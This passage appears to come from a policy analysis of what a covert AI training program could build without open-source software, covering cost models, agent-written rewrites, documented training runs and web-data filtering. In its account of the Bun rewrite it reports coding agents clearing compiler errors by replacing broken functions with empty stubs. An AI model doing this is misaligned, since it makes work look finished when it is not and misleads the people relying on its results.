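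| What a team would rewrite | a and b | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch core, as an easy project | 2.4 and 1.05 | 259 |
| PyTorch core, as a middling project | 3.0 and 1.12 | 522 |
| PyTorch core, as a project tightly bound to its hardware | 3.6 and 1.20 | 1,081 |
| All main code, middling | 3.0 and 1.12 | 696 |
| All main code and tests, middling | 3.0 and 1.12 | 1,015 |

The choice of coefficients alone changes the cost estimate by a factor of four. Many calculators default to the lowest pair, including the one Bagnara (2002) ran on an academic software library in *Some numbers about the PPL*.

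The estimated cost also varies widely with the wage assumed. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a researcher or engineer at a leading AI company costs about $330,000 a year, including shares and taxes. At that rate, 522 person-years would cost $172 million. Open Hub's *Estimated Cost* prices a project of 607,427 lines at $9.2 million for 167 person-years, or about $55,000 per person-year. At that rate, 522 person-years would cost $29 million.

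### Why the formula is wrong in both directions

A secret program would not need all of PyTorch. The repository includes code in Java and in Metal, Apple's language for graphics chips, which would be useless to a team training language models on one make of data-centre GPU. If such a team needed only a tenth of the core, which is a guess, the formula gives 40 person-years for about 92,000 lines, or $13 million at the higher wage. OpenNN, another neural-network library, is much shorter than that, but its developers recommend it for small applications, not clusters. The team would also need to replace the distributed-training library, Megatron-LM. Rewriting all 269,000 lines of it would add 132 person-years to the estimate.

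A line count doesn't measure how much work went into getting the lines right. In a talk reported by LWN, a Linux news site, the speaker complained that COCOMO treats only added lines as progress, so a programmer who spends a month removing dead code appears to have done nothing. The US Government Accountability Office cautions in *Estimating Software Size* that counts vary a lot with the programming language and the counting method, and tells estimators to compare a program only with similar ones.

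PyTorch's users have done much of its testing. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, lists 25,154 copies of the repository that outside developers have made to work on, and 17,043 open issues, which are mostly bug reports and requests. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) examined closed issues about PyTorch's compiler and confirmed 116 bugs that produced wrong results. Such bugs are especially troublesome in training because the program may keep running while the model learns slightly worse than it should, and developers can't tell at first whether the cause is the code, the data or the idea.

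The libraries built on top of the framework have a similar history of bugs being reported and fixed. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) draws on reports of bugs that the developers of three such libraries had accepted and fixed, including crashes in the middle of training. A team that rebuilt the software to train one kind of model on one kind of chip would run into fewer bugs than PyTorch's users did, but it would have to find them all itself.

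Knowing how many hours people spent on PyTorch would help, but such numbers are hard to get for open-source projects. MathBlog explains that nobody can verify whether a contributor worked part-time or full-time, and some contributors get no credit. The article instead uses 93 NASA projects from 1971 to 1987, whose staff hours were recorded. Software from that period is an unreliable guide to the effort needed to write GPU kernels.

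Building a usable replacement could plausibly take from tens of person-years to several hundred. These estimates don't support a more precise figure.

### The share of a whole program

Cottier and colleagues also estimated what it cost to develop GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research and engineering staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. These shares include experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run, but not buildings or the purchase of data.

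The hardware share includes only the value the chips lost while the developers were using them. For GPT-4 that share was $90 million, which implies a total development cost of roughly $140 million to $190 million. Rewriting the whole PyTorch core at $172 million would have cost about as much as developing GPT-4, while the $13 million version would have added less than a tenth to the total.

A company that owns a large cluster can spread its price over many models. A secret program might train only one or two, so the cost of rebuilding the software is better compared with the cluster's full purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million. The full rewrite would cost about a fifth of that, and the small one less than 2%.

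GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no comparable breakdown seems to exist for a recent model. Cottier and colleagues warn against projecting the staff share forward from so few cases, but they found that the purchase price of frontier hardware had grown about 2.5 times a year. Three more years of that growth would turn $800 million into $12.5 billion. Unless engineers' pay has risen just as fast, the software would now be a much smaller share of a frontier project's cost.

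### An illustrative budget

The next example uses invented numbers for a smaller program. It has 300 staff and 20,000 H100s, enough to train GPT-4 in about a month. The staff is close in size to the list of 284 contributors to GPT-4, though many of those worked on it only part of the time. If the program can't download anything, it writes 200,000 lines of code to cover the framework, distributed training and inference. The COCOMO estimate for that work is 94 person-years.

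| Item | With downloads | Without downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips with servers and network, $50,000 each | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Buildings, power and cooling | $300 million | $300 million |
| 300 staff for three years, $330,000 a year each | $297 million | $297 million |
| Data and evaluation | $100 million | $100 million |
| Writing 200,000 lines of software | $0 | $31 million |
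| Total | $1,697 million | $1,728 million |

The downloads save less than 2%, but the table doesn't include the time it takes to write the software. COCOMO's second formula estimates this time as 2.5 × (person-months)^0.35 for intermediate projects, which gives 29 months for a team of 39. If the site and the chips were ready after 18 months, the software would not be ready for another 11 months.

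That delay would cost far more than the programming. Keeping 300 people on the payroll for another 11 months costs $91 million. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear, so $1 billion worth would lose roughly $250 million over those 11 months. In practice a team would start training with a rough early version, so the delay would probably be shorter, but even a few months would cost more than the $31 million for programming.

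The 39 engineers might also be hard to find. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimate that about 3,000 programmers wrote over 93% of widely used open-source code, measured by replacement cost. Presumably few people can write a fast kernel or debug data exchange between thousands of chips, and a secret program would have to recruit them without being able to explain the job.

Every recruit is also one more person who could report the program. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to uncover covert AI projects, and suggests copying a US financial regulator's scheme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Suppose each person in the example has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of exposing the program, independently of the others. With 300 people over three years, the chance of exposure is 59%. With 339 people and 11 more months, it is 74%. The one-in-a-thousand figure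 is made up, and real leaks are not independent, but more people and more time raise the risk under almost any assumption.

### Engineers who already know PyTorch

A shared framework also reduces the time spent training staff. Engineers learn PyTorch at university or in their first job, so a new employee can read a PyTorch project on the first day. A private framework would be unfamiliar to everyone except the people who wrote it. If 200 of the 300 staff in the example needed three months each to learn it, the program would lose 50 person-years, more than half of what it took to write the software. Researchers who wanted to try a published method would also have to translate its code into the private framework first.

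A team that had to write its own framework could reduce this loss by imitating PyTorch's commands, so that existing skills would carry over to the new code. No one can withdraw those skills, because people who learned PyTorch would still know how to use the existing versions if its maintainers stopped publishing new ones.

### Rebuilding with AI coding agents

All of these figures assume that people write the code, an assumption that has looked increasingly doubtful since early 2026. Several projects have now produced very large programs using groups of coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run the program, read the errors and try again.

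*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser, used Anthropic's Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. The work took 11 days and cost around $165,000 at list prices. About 64 copies of Claude worked at a time. One agent translated each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Fixing one structural problem exposed some 16,000 compiler errors, and at one point the agents cleared such errors by replacing the broken functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed their instructions. The finished version passed Bun's whole test suite, but users and developers later found 19 things that the rewrite had broken, all of which have been repaired. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is describing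 his own employer's product, but the code is public.

Sumner thinks the same job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. COCOMO estimates 285 person-years for a program of that length. Most of the gap comes from the existing design rather than from AI. COCOMO assumes that someone has to design, write and test the program from the beginning, whereas Sumner had a finished design and only needed to express it in another language. With AI agents, the work took 11 days of one engineer's attention instead of the estimated three person-years.

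Sumner paid about 31 cents per original line, and at that price the PyTorch core would cost $284,000 to translate. The COCOMO estimate at the higher wage was 600 times as much. The cost of rebuilding PyTorch without the original code must lie between the two.

Estimates based on the length of the finished code are also inaccurate when agents write it. A calculator by Boyter, a programmer, estimated that regenerating one codebase would cost $14, with a warning that this ignored heavy debugging. Sumner's agents produced 690 million tokens for about 780,000 lines of Rust, or nearly 900 tokens per line, whereas a line of code usually contains about ten. Almost all of the output went into planning, reviewing and fixing.

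In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini reports an experiment closer to starting from nothing. Sixteen agents used Rust to write a compiler for the programming language C, without internet access or an existing program to translate. In two weeks and for just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines, which would take 43 person-years by COCOMO's estimate. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and passes 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

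The compiler also produces slow code, which would matter a lot to a secret AI program. Even with all its optimizations on, its code is less efficient than what GCC, the standard open-source compiler, produces with all optimizations off. Carlini tried hard to fix this and other defects, but new features kept breaking old ones. In the illustrative budget, software that ran the chips 10% slower would require about $110 million of extra hardware, more than three times the cost of writing the software by hand. Newer models may well do better, since Carlini used one from February and Sumner used a more capable one a few months later.

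One objection is that both men had existing software or tests to check the agents' work against. Sumner had the original program and a suite of about 60,000 tests that worked whatever language Bun was written in. Carlini had public test suites, and when his agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, he had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler the rest, which narrowed down where the faults were. He says he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison 2026) summarizes a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who concludes that AI automates the writing of code and makes design and judgement more important.

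Work on AI software has the same dependence. *VibeTensor* (2026) is the closest anyone has come to replacing a framework this way. Its developers had agents write a PyTorch-style library with automatic gradients and its own GPU memory management. They relied on builds, tests and comparisons instead of reading each change, and they call the result a research system. *Kernel Forge* (2026), a tool that uses agents to write faster kernels, tests each new kernel by comparing its output with PyTorch's.

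A secret program with a copy of PyTorch could do the same, but it wouldn't need a replacement. Agents would be more useful for modifying that copy, for instance by adding a feature that developers had added to the public version since the copy was made. The program would also need a good coding model. It could use a company's model, though the company might notice what it was building, or run an open-weights model on its own chips.

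A team without a copy of PyTorch could still test part of its work, because some of the right answers come from mathematics. In the earlier example of a model with one parameter, w = 3, the gradient was 4. The team could check this by raising w to 3.001 and recalculating the loss, which rises from 1 to 1.004004, or about 4 per unit of w. Agents could run millions of checks like this without PyTorch's output.

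No such check exists for speed, or for faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together for weeks. Agents would need to test on the cluster itself to find those faults, and it could not be used for training while they did.

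## What documented training runs took from open code and what they still had to build

A few teams outside the richest AI companies have trained large models and published what they downloaded, what they wrote themselves and what broke. Three of them pretrained a model from scratch and gave enough figures to compare. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a run in China. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained on a public machine. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is by Hugging Face, which runs a large website for sharing models and datasets, and describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a model small enough to run on a phone.

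| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Chips | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion per token) | 14.8 trillion | 2,048 H800s | 2.8 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | Up to 4,096 GH200s | Over 6 million | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 384 H100s | 0.28 million | 2.0 × 10^23 |

The last column uses the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. The GH200 combines a similar GPU with a CPU. DeepSeek's count of 671 billion parameters excludes an extra module that brings the published model to the 685 billion mentioned earlier. The draft treaty would ban the first two runs and require approval and monitoring for the third.

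### Copying a library, changing it or writing a new one

The Swiss team reused the most. It took a copy of Megatron-LM, ran it inside Nvidia software packages that come with PyTorch installed, and adapted a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, from the French company Mistral. Its own additions were mostly scientific, including a new optimizer, a new activation function (the simple curve that a model applies to numbers between matrix multiplications) and a loss intended to reduce how much text the model memorizes. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model, Hernández-Cano and colleagues needed 30% to 40% fewer tokens to reach the same loss as a standard design.

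Even a small change to the design could require lower-level work. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new activation function made PyTorch's compiler fail in some versions of the software, which stopped the model from running. The researchers who invented the function had written it in Python and needed someone who could program the chip. The supercomputing centre's engineers wrote a custom kernel to get around the failure, then made it about 20% faster.

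Hugging Face had built its own library, Nanotron, for earlier models. It calls this a major investment and suggests that other teams might do better to copy and extend an existing library, as the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab did with TorchTitan. Hugging Face's release post, *SmolLM3* (2025), accurately says that the model was built with public datasets and training frameworks, but the playbook shows that the frameworks needed substantial repair along the way.

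DeepSeek wrote the most code of its own. Its training framework, HAI-LLM, runs on PyTorch, but the company's engineers built the distributed-training layer themselves because, with the model's experts spread over many servers, the chips would otherwise have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, DualPipe, arranges the work so that most exchanges happen while the chips are calculating. The engineers also wrote kernels that handle the traffic with 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, and they cut memory use enough to do without tensor parallelism. For inference, DeepSeek started from an early copy of vLLM and changed it heavily.

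Megatron-Core, a free library, now seems to provide most of the speed that DeepSeek had to write its own software to get, so a team starting today would have less reason to do the same. DeepSeek's figures work out to about 1,540 tokens per second per chip, only about 9% more than the 1,412 that Nvidia's engineers got from Megatron-Core with the same model design. However, Nvidia's test was easier than a real run, and its chips had faster links than DeepSeek's.

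DeepSeek has also published parts of its code. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) refers readers to public repositories for DualPipe, the 3FS file system, and timing data from the company's clusters. A forum post titled *Deepseek* reproduces the release notes for several of DeepSeek's tools, including DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers. Its core is about 300 lines long, according to the notes. COCOMO would give an estimate of less than a month for a program that short, but the code is valuable because of what DeepSeek had learned about the chip before writing it.

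After the DualPipe schedule became public, other people improved it. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that feeding data in from both ends of the pipeline is unnecessary. Without this feature, the chips no longer have to hold two copies of the parameters. A secret program could download the improved version, but if it had invented DualPipe and kept it private, nobody outside would have pointed out the improvement.

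Reinforcement learning has needed more new code than pretraining. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion per token. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weights model from China, so it did no pretraining of its own. It then trained the model with worked examples and reinforcement learning on up to 512 H200s, which are H100s with more memory. The company wrote prime-rl for this run and released it with the full recipe and many of the training tasks, so other teams can reuse them. Prime Intellect says the library scales to thousands of GPUs, although the largest run in the report used 512.

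### The fault that made Hugging Face start again

SmolLM3 ran into four problems in a row, and all of them had escaped more than 100 small experiments.

Training slowed sharply within hours of the launch. The dataset took up 24 terabytes, and the shared storage system kept moving parts of it to slower disks to make room for other teams' files, so the engineers copied the whole dataset onto every server. A replacement for a failed server would have needed an hour and a half to copy the data, so they kept a spare with everything already on it.

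The slowdowns continued even when the engineers ran the job on a single server. They eventually noticed that the slowdowns were worse when the planned run was longer. The part of Nanotron that fetches training text was building an index that grew with the number of steps. Nobody would notice the effect in a test of 32,000 steps, but the real run had 3.2 million. The team replaced that part with an older one it trusted.

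The replacement made the loss noisier because it read long documents from beginning to end, so a single bad file could fill an entire batch. Shuffling the text in advance solved this in about an hour.

Training then ran smoothly for two days. At around a trillion tokens, the team compared the model with its predecessor, SmolLM2, at the same stage. SmolLM2 was doing better, despite having only 1.7 billion parameters and a poorer mix of data. The new model's loss was still falling and its test scores still rising, so the ordinary logs showed no sign of a fault.

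The main difference left to check was tensor parallelism. The new model was too big for one chip, so the software split each matrix in half across two chips. Before training begins, the software fills the matrices with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Both chips had the same seed, so the two halves began with related values, and the model learned less efficiently than it should have. The engineers confirmed this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the split. They fixed the problem by adding each chip's number to the shared seed, which gave each chip a different one. They then discarded the trillion tokens of training and started again.

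Hugging Face attributes 46,080 GPU-hours to the restart and debugging, or about $92,000 at the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumes in its report. Hugging Face found the cause within a day of noticing the gap, and credits this to having tested almost everything else. It could also compare the run with saved copies of SmolLM2 from every stage of training, whereas a team with no earlier model of its own might not have known anything was wrong.

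### Faults beneath the training library

The Swiss run had most of its trouble in software that AI researchers rarely look at. Coles and colleagues list a long series of faults, of which these are a selection:

| Fault | What the engineers saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The network delayed control messages when it was busy | Training slowed as they added servers | Traced the cause with industry partners and corrected the open network library |
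| Two parts of the Linux kernel got in each other's way | Servers crashed during long jobs | Patched Nvidia's driver |
| Linux kept copies of files in GPU memory and failed to remove them | Some chips ran out of memory at unpredictable times | Cleared the copies and checked each server before a job |
| Nvidia's runtime compiler sometimes crashed | Large jobs almost never started | Built a package with a newer version |
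| Other users' jobs competed for the same disks | Speed varied from run to run | Moved the training text to faster storage |

Several of these faults did not show up in small tests. The compiler crashed only occasionally on any one server, but a job on thousands of chips cannot start if even one server fails. A team also may not know which of the publicly available fixes it needs. A developer had reported and repaired the kernel fault in 2022, three years before the run, but the newest kernel that the centre had validated for its machine still lacked the repair.

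The same arithmetic caught the Swiss team during reinforcement learning, for which it used the open library verl with the inference engine SGLang. Each copy of the engine picked a random port, a numbered channel for network messages, and two copies on one server sometimes picked the same one. Coles and colleagues put the chance of a clash at about 0.6% on a small system and 78% on 256 servers. This is roughly what one would expect if every server carried the small risk independently:

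1 − 0.994^256 ≈ 0.79

The engineers corrected the fault in verl's code. They also had to apply patches that the developers of these libraries had not yet released, and each attempt to build a working package of the libraries took eight to ten hours.

### Failing chips

Chips also break, and two older accounts from Meta show how much this disrupts training. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3 that it had trained on 992 Nvidia A100s. Over about two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers took more than 100 servers out of use. When the loss shot up, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate.

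Two years later, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. But the software had become much better at recovering, and only three interruptions needed a lot of manual work.

Meta's numbers imply about one interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours. If the rate per chip stayed the same, a program with 1,000 chips would be interrupted about every two days, and one with 20,000 chips about every two and a half hours. The larger program would therefore need automatic recovery, while the smaller one could manage without it. The parts needed to build automatic recovery are public. The Swiss team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, an interval chosen with a published formula that weighs the time spent saving against the expected time between failures, and restarted the job using standard features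 of Slurm.

A secret program might have a higher failure rate than Meta's if it ran used or smuggled chips without a warranty. No published account of a training run gives a failure rate for such chips.

### Numerical instability

Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can in theory double a chip's speed, which would appeal to a program that can't buy more chips. The method is hard to get right, though, even though it is easy to describe.

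One difficulty is that 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range. In the format DeepSeek used, the largest number is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. The software therefore multiplies each group of numbers by a common factor to fit them into this range. If a group contains one value of 1,000 and many around 0.001, shrinking the 1,000 to 448 also shrinks the small values to about 0.0004, which the chip rounds to zero. DeepSeek used small groups, each with its own factor, so that an extreme value affects only the few other numbers in its group.

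The other difficulty was that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up the products of 8-bit numbers. In a test that added 4,096 products at a time, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek got around this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It then trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and found that their loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit versions.

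*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of the stability of 8-bit training, takes DeepSeek's custom kernels as a sign that earlier 8-bit methods were not good enough for economical training. It also warns that a new method may work only with the model designs and settings its inventors tested.

The Swiss team tried 8-bit training late in its own run, months after DeepSeek had published its account of a successful 8-bit run. Training sped up by about 26%, but after roughly 300 billion tokens the loss jumped, and the team went back to 16-bit numbers. Those 300 billion tokens were 2% of the whole run but three times as many as Hugging Face used in its tests of the 3-billion-parameter model, so a normal small experiment might well have missed the problem. Even with DeepSeek's description available, another capable team's attempt failed, though the two models had different designs and the failure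 doesn't show that DeepSeek's method is unsound.

Apart from this trial, the Swiss run went more smoothly than its engineers had expected. The loss became an invalid number once, probably because of a hardware fault, and they replayed that stretch from a checkpoint. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to a checkpoint. Compared with the run recorded in the OPT-175B logbook, both runs suggest that the public recipes for ordinary 16-bit training have become fairly dependable. DeepSeek's 8-bit training succeeded after extensive preparation that another team would have to copy closely or repeat.

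### Choosing the data and the settings

Teams also have to decide how much of each kind of text to use, and when. *Olmo 3* (2025), by the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, shows how much this can matter. The institute trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then switched to about 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, science and code. This second stage added less than 2% to the number of training tokens, but the average score on mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8. A third stage, which taught the model to handle longer texts, lowered the score to 54.4.

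Published advice about data mixtures doesn't always transfer. An earlier study had recommended making code a quarter of the training text because it seemed to improve reasoning in general. When Hugging Face tried this, scores on English tests fell noticeably, so it settled on 10%. In earlier projects, it had also tried automatic methods for choosing the proportions, but they did no better than careful experiments by hand.

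These experiments use chips as well as labour. Hugging Face used 115,200 GPU-hours on them, 42% as many as on the main run. DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of $5.6 million excludes its earlier research and experiments. A secret program that copied a published recipe exactly could skip many of the tests and save computing power, which it would find harder to replace than programming time. It would save less the more its model differed from the published one in size, data or purpose. Hugging Face's rule of thumb is that a change that hurts a small model will also hurt a large one, but a change that helps a small model may not help at larger scale.

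The Swiss team had little time for such tests at full scale. Its 70-billion-parameter model improved less than expected in the last phase of training, when the steps get smaller, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that the steps were too small from the beginning. They say the tight schedule kept them from working out how step size should change with model size. They had to guess, even with a public supercomputer, colleagues working in the open and all the published literature.

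### How much of this is now in writing

Much more material from training runs is public now than a few years ago. The OPT-175B logbook was unusual in 2022. *OLMo* (2024), the report on the Allen Institute's first OLMo model, announced the release of more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, all the training measurements, and tools that show which text the model processed at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adds the training and evaluation code, datasets and logs for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

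Checkpoints like these could help a secret team find faults in its own training run, a use their developers probably didn't have in mind. Hugging Face found its seed fault by comparing a new model with an old one at the same stage of training. A team without an old model could make a similar comparison with someone else's public checkpoints, if the two models were alike enough in size and data.

Written accounts seem to help most with small-scale work. Pluralis says in *From Base to Reasoning Model* that one researcher reproduced the main stages of post-training on a single server within weeks, mainly by following a recipe like SmolLM3's. This is the company's own claim, but it is plausible because a single server avoids nearly all the faults in the Swiss list.

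Hugging Face goes further and says that two or three people with enough computing power could probably pretrain a model like Llama 3 today. It says dozens of contributors needed a year to build the software and data for BLOOM, an open model of GPT-3's size released in 2022. The Swiss project names a core team of 17 and three leads, plus about 70 other contributors, and the Allen Institute credits 18 people with developing the base models for OLMo 2. Many of the Swiss contributors worked on languages, safety and legal compliance, which a secret program might neglect. But two or three people can only run the training if others look after the cluster, the libraries and the data. Hugging Face's own staff had that support, so its estimate is best read as the size of the training team within a larger organization.

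The knowledge that remains tacit is mostly about diagnosing problems. The Swiss engineers had to decide whether a slow run was due to the disks, the network, a driver or the model. The paper reports the causes they found, but reading it doesn't give other people the skill to diagnose a new problem. Coles and colleagues are trying to turn some of this skill into software. They are developing a tool that condenses hardware measurements into a simple score, so that less experienced users can see whether they are wasting the chips, and another that rejects servers that seem faulty before a job starts. If other centres build and publish similar tools, a secret program could download some of the expertise it would now have to hire.

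### Published AI work from Russia, Iran and North Korea

Developers in heavily sanctioned countries have trouble buying chips and getting support from chipmakers, so their published work is the closest available comparison to a constrained program. That work clearly shows that they use open software, but it provides much less evidence of how good their best systems are.

In June 2022 the Russian internet company Yandex published YaLM 100B, a 100-billion-parameter language model. Yandex trained it for 65 days on 800 A100s with Microsoft's DeepSpeed and said it had taken ideas from Megatron-LM's example code. The release came four months after the United States tightened its export controls on Russia, so the model shows little about training under lasting restrictions. Yandex later published YaFSDP, its own faster version of PyTorch's sharding method, which is better evidence of skill because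 a team has to understand the public code well to speed it up.

Sber, a Russian state-controlled bank under American sanctions, released the weights of a 702-billion-parameter model, GigaChat 3 Ultra, in November 2025. Sber says it trained the model from scratch. The design closely follows DeepSeek-V3, and the model runs on vLLM and SGLang. The bank evidently had access to the design and the inference engines despite the sanctions. But copying a strong model's design doesn't guarantee similar performance, which also depends on the data, the length of training and the post-training.

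Published Iranian work is smaller in scale. For example, researchers at the University of Tehran made PersianMind by adding Persian words to the vocabulary of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and training it further on nearly 2 billion tokens. This is a sensible way to get a useful Persian model, but it used less than 1/7,000 as much text as the Swiss run and avoided the problems of training on thousands of chips.

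Hyuk Kim's 2024 survey for the website 38 North describes North Korean work on tasks such as checking whether people wear masks properly and simulating battles with reinforcement learning. Projects like these can run on a few ordinary GPUs. They suggest that North Korean researchers know the methods, but they are not evidence of a large training run.

The documented runs would not reveal a secret program if one existed, since a state that hid its best work would publish only the rest. A paper's citation of PyTorch or DeepSpeed also doesn't indicate a dangerous capability, because students worldwide use the same libraries for coursework.

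### Why a hidden team would probably do worse

Failed projects seldom publish a report. Hugging Face says that even successful teams usually describe only what worked, which is why it included its own mistakes in its report. Nobody knows how many groups downloaded the same software, bought chips and never produced a good model. The published runs show that the downloads can be enough for a capable team, but not how often they are.

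The successful teams also had help that a secret program would lack. Coles and colleagues call the technical support from HPE, which built the supercomputer, and from Nvidia instrumental to the project, and four employees of the two companies are co-authors of the paper. With industry partners, they traced the network delays to messages sent in the wrong traffic class. A secret team with the same machine might have taken weeks or months to find the cause alone, or it might have accepted the lower speed.

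That correction is in the public version of the network library, and later releases of Nvidia's software fixed the runtime compiler and the memory fault. A secret program with up-to-date copies and similar hardware would therefore avoid many of the problems that took up so much of the Swiss team's time. It would benefit less on an unusual cluster, or one that mixed several kinds of chips, because fewer people would have run into the same faults before.

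## Experiments on web corpora: what Common Crawl and its filtered versions supply

A team with working chips and software still needs trillions of tokens of text. The main free source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying public web pages since 2007 and giving the copies away. It uses a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a 17-day crawl of 2.10 billion pages.

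Raw pages make poor training text because they are full of menus, adverts and spam, and many are copies of one another. Turning them into a corpus takes several steps, most of which researchers have tested by training models that differ only in their data.

### From saved pages to plain text

Common Crawl publishes each crawl in several forms. WARC files contain the full code of every page, and for the June crawl they take up 82.68 tebibytes (TiB) compressed. WET files contain only the text that Common Crawl has extracted, and take up 5.69 TiB.

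Starting from the WET files saves work but produces a worse model, because they still contain much of the menu text. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on text from three extraction methods and scored them on 22 tasks, where 0 means guessing and 100 a perfect result. Models trained on the WET text scored 20.7, while those trained on text that two open-source tools extracted from the full pages scored 24.1 and 24.5. The two tools were about equally good, but one was eight times faster.

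The software then identifies the language of each page and drops pages in languages the team doesn't want. In a Common Crawl sample used in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), the English filter left 28% of the tokens. The software next applies simple rules to remove junk. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face chose such rules for FineWeb, a corpus of English web text. Hugging Face compared over 50 statistics between a better and a worse set of pages, tried 16 candidate rules in small training runs and kept three. One rule drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. The three rules together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%.

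### Removing copies with MinHash

The web contains many near-copies, such as the same press release on a hundred sites. Two billion pages form about 2 × 10^18 pairs, far too many to compare one by one. MinHash is a shortcut that replaces each page with a short list of numbers.

Software can compare two texts by cutting each into overlapping pairs of words. "The cat sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the rug" contain six different pairs between them and share four, so their similarity is 4/6, or 67%. A hash function turns each pair into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same pair. For each text, the software keeps only the smallest number.

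| Word pair | Found in | First hash function | Second hash function |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | A and B | 52 | 43 |
| cat sat | A and B | 17 | 70 |
| sat on | A and B | 88 | 29 |
| on the | A and B | 35 | 91 |
| the mat | A only | 61 | 12 |
| the rug | B only | 24 | 56 |

The first function gives both texts a smallest number of 17, so they match. The second gives 12 for A and 29 for B, so they don't. The texts match whenever the smallest of all six numbers belongs to a shared pair, which has a 4/6 chance of happening. The chance of a match therefore equals the similarity, however long the texts are.

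For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used phrases of five words and 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. The software treats two pages as copies if all eight numbers match in at least one group. For pages with similarity s, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − s^8)^14

| Similarity | Chance that the software treats the pages as copies |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 67% | 43% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 85% | 99% |

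The grouping makes the cut-off fairly sharp. It also avoids most of the comparisons, since the software only has to look for pages with identical groups of numbers.

Hugging Face first removed duplicate pages across all 96 snapshots (Common Crawl's name for its separate crawls), starting with the newest. This cut the oldest snapshots by up to 90% but barely improved the models. To find out why, Penedo and colleagues trained one model on the pages that had survived from a 2013 snapshot and another on pages that the process had removed from it. The model trained on the removed pages was better. An old page had survived only if no later crawl contained a similar page, and many of the surviving pages were adverts or lists of keywords. FineWeb therefore removes duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens. The last filters reduced this to 15 trillion.

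### Choosing the better pages

The later corpora keep only the pages that a classifier, a small program trained on labelled examples, rates highly. To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They trained a classifier on these scores and ran it over all of FineWeb, keeping 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. The run took 6,000 H100-hours, which would cost $12,000 at $2 an hour.

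Li and colleagues tried seven ways to select pages and got the best result from one of the simplest, a classifier that looks at words and pairs of words. Asking a language model whether each page was useful worked less well, and choosing the pages that other pages link to most was worse than not selecting at all. The classifier's success depended mostly on which good examples it was trained on. Examples written as instructions and answers, together with popular posts from a forum where people explain things simply, worked better than Wikipedia or books. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in selecting pages, so a secret program would lose little by having no human annotators.

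The last step is mixing in other sources. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers raised the 22-task score by 2.2 points for C4, an older Google corpus built from a single 2019 snapshot, but lowered it by 1.2 points for the best filtered corpus. Good filtering can apparently make some of these extra sources unnecessary, at least for the general tasks in this test. Code and mathematics are exceptions, and Li and colleagues added both for their largest run.

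### What changes when only the text changes

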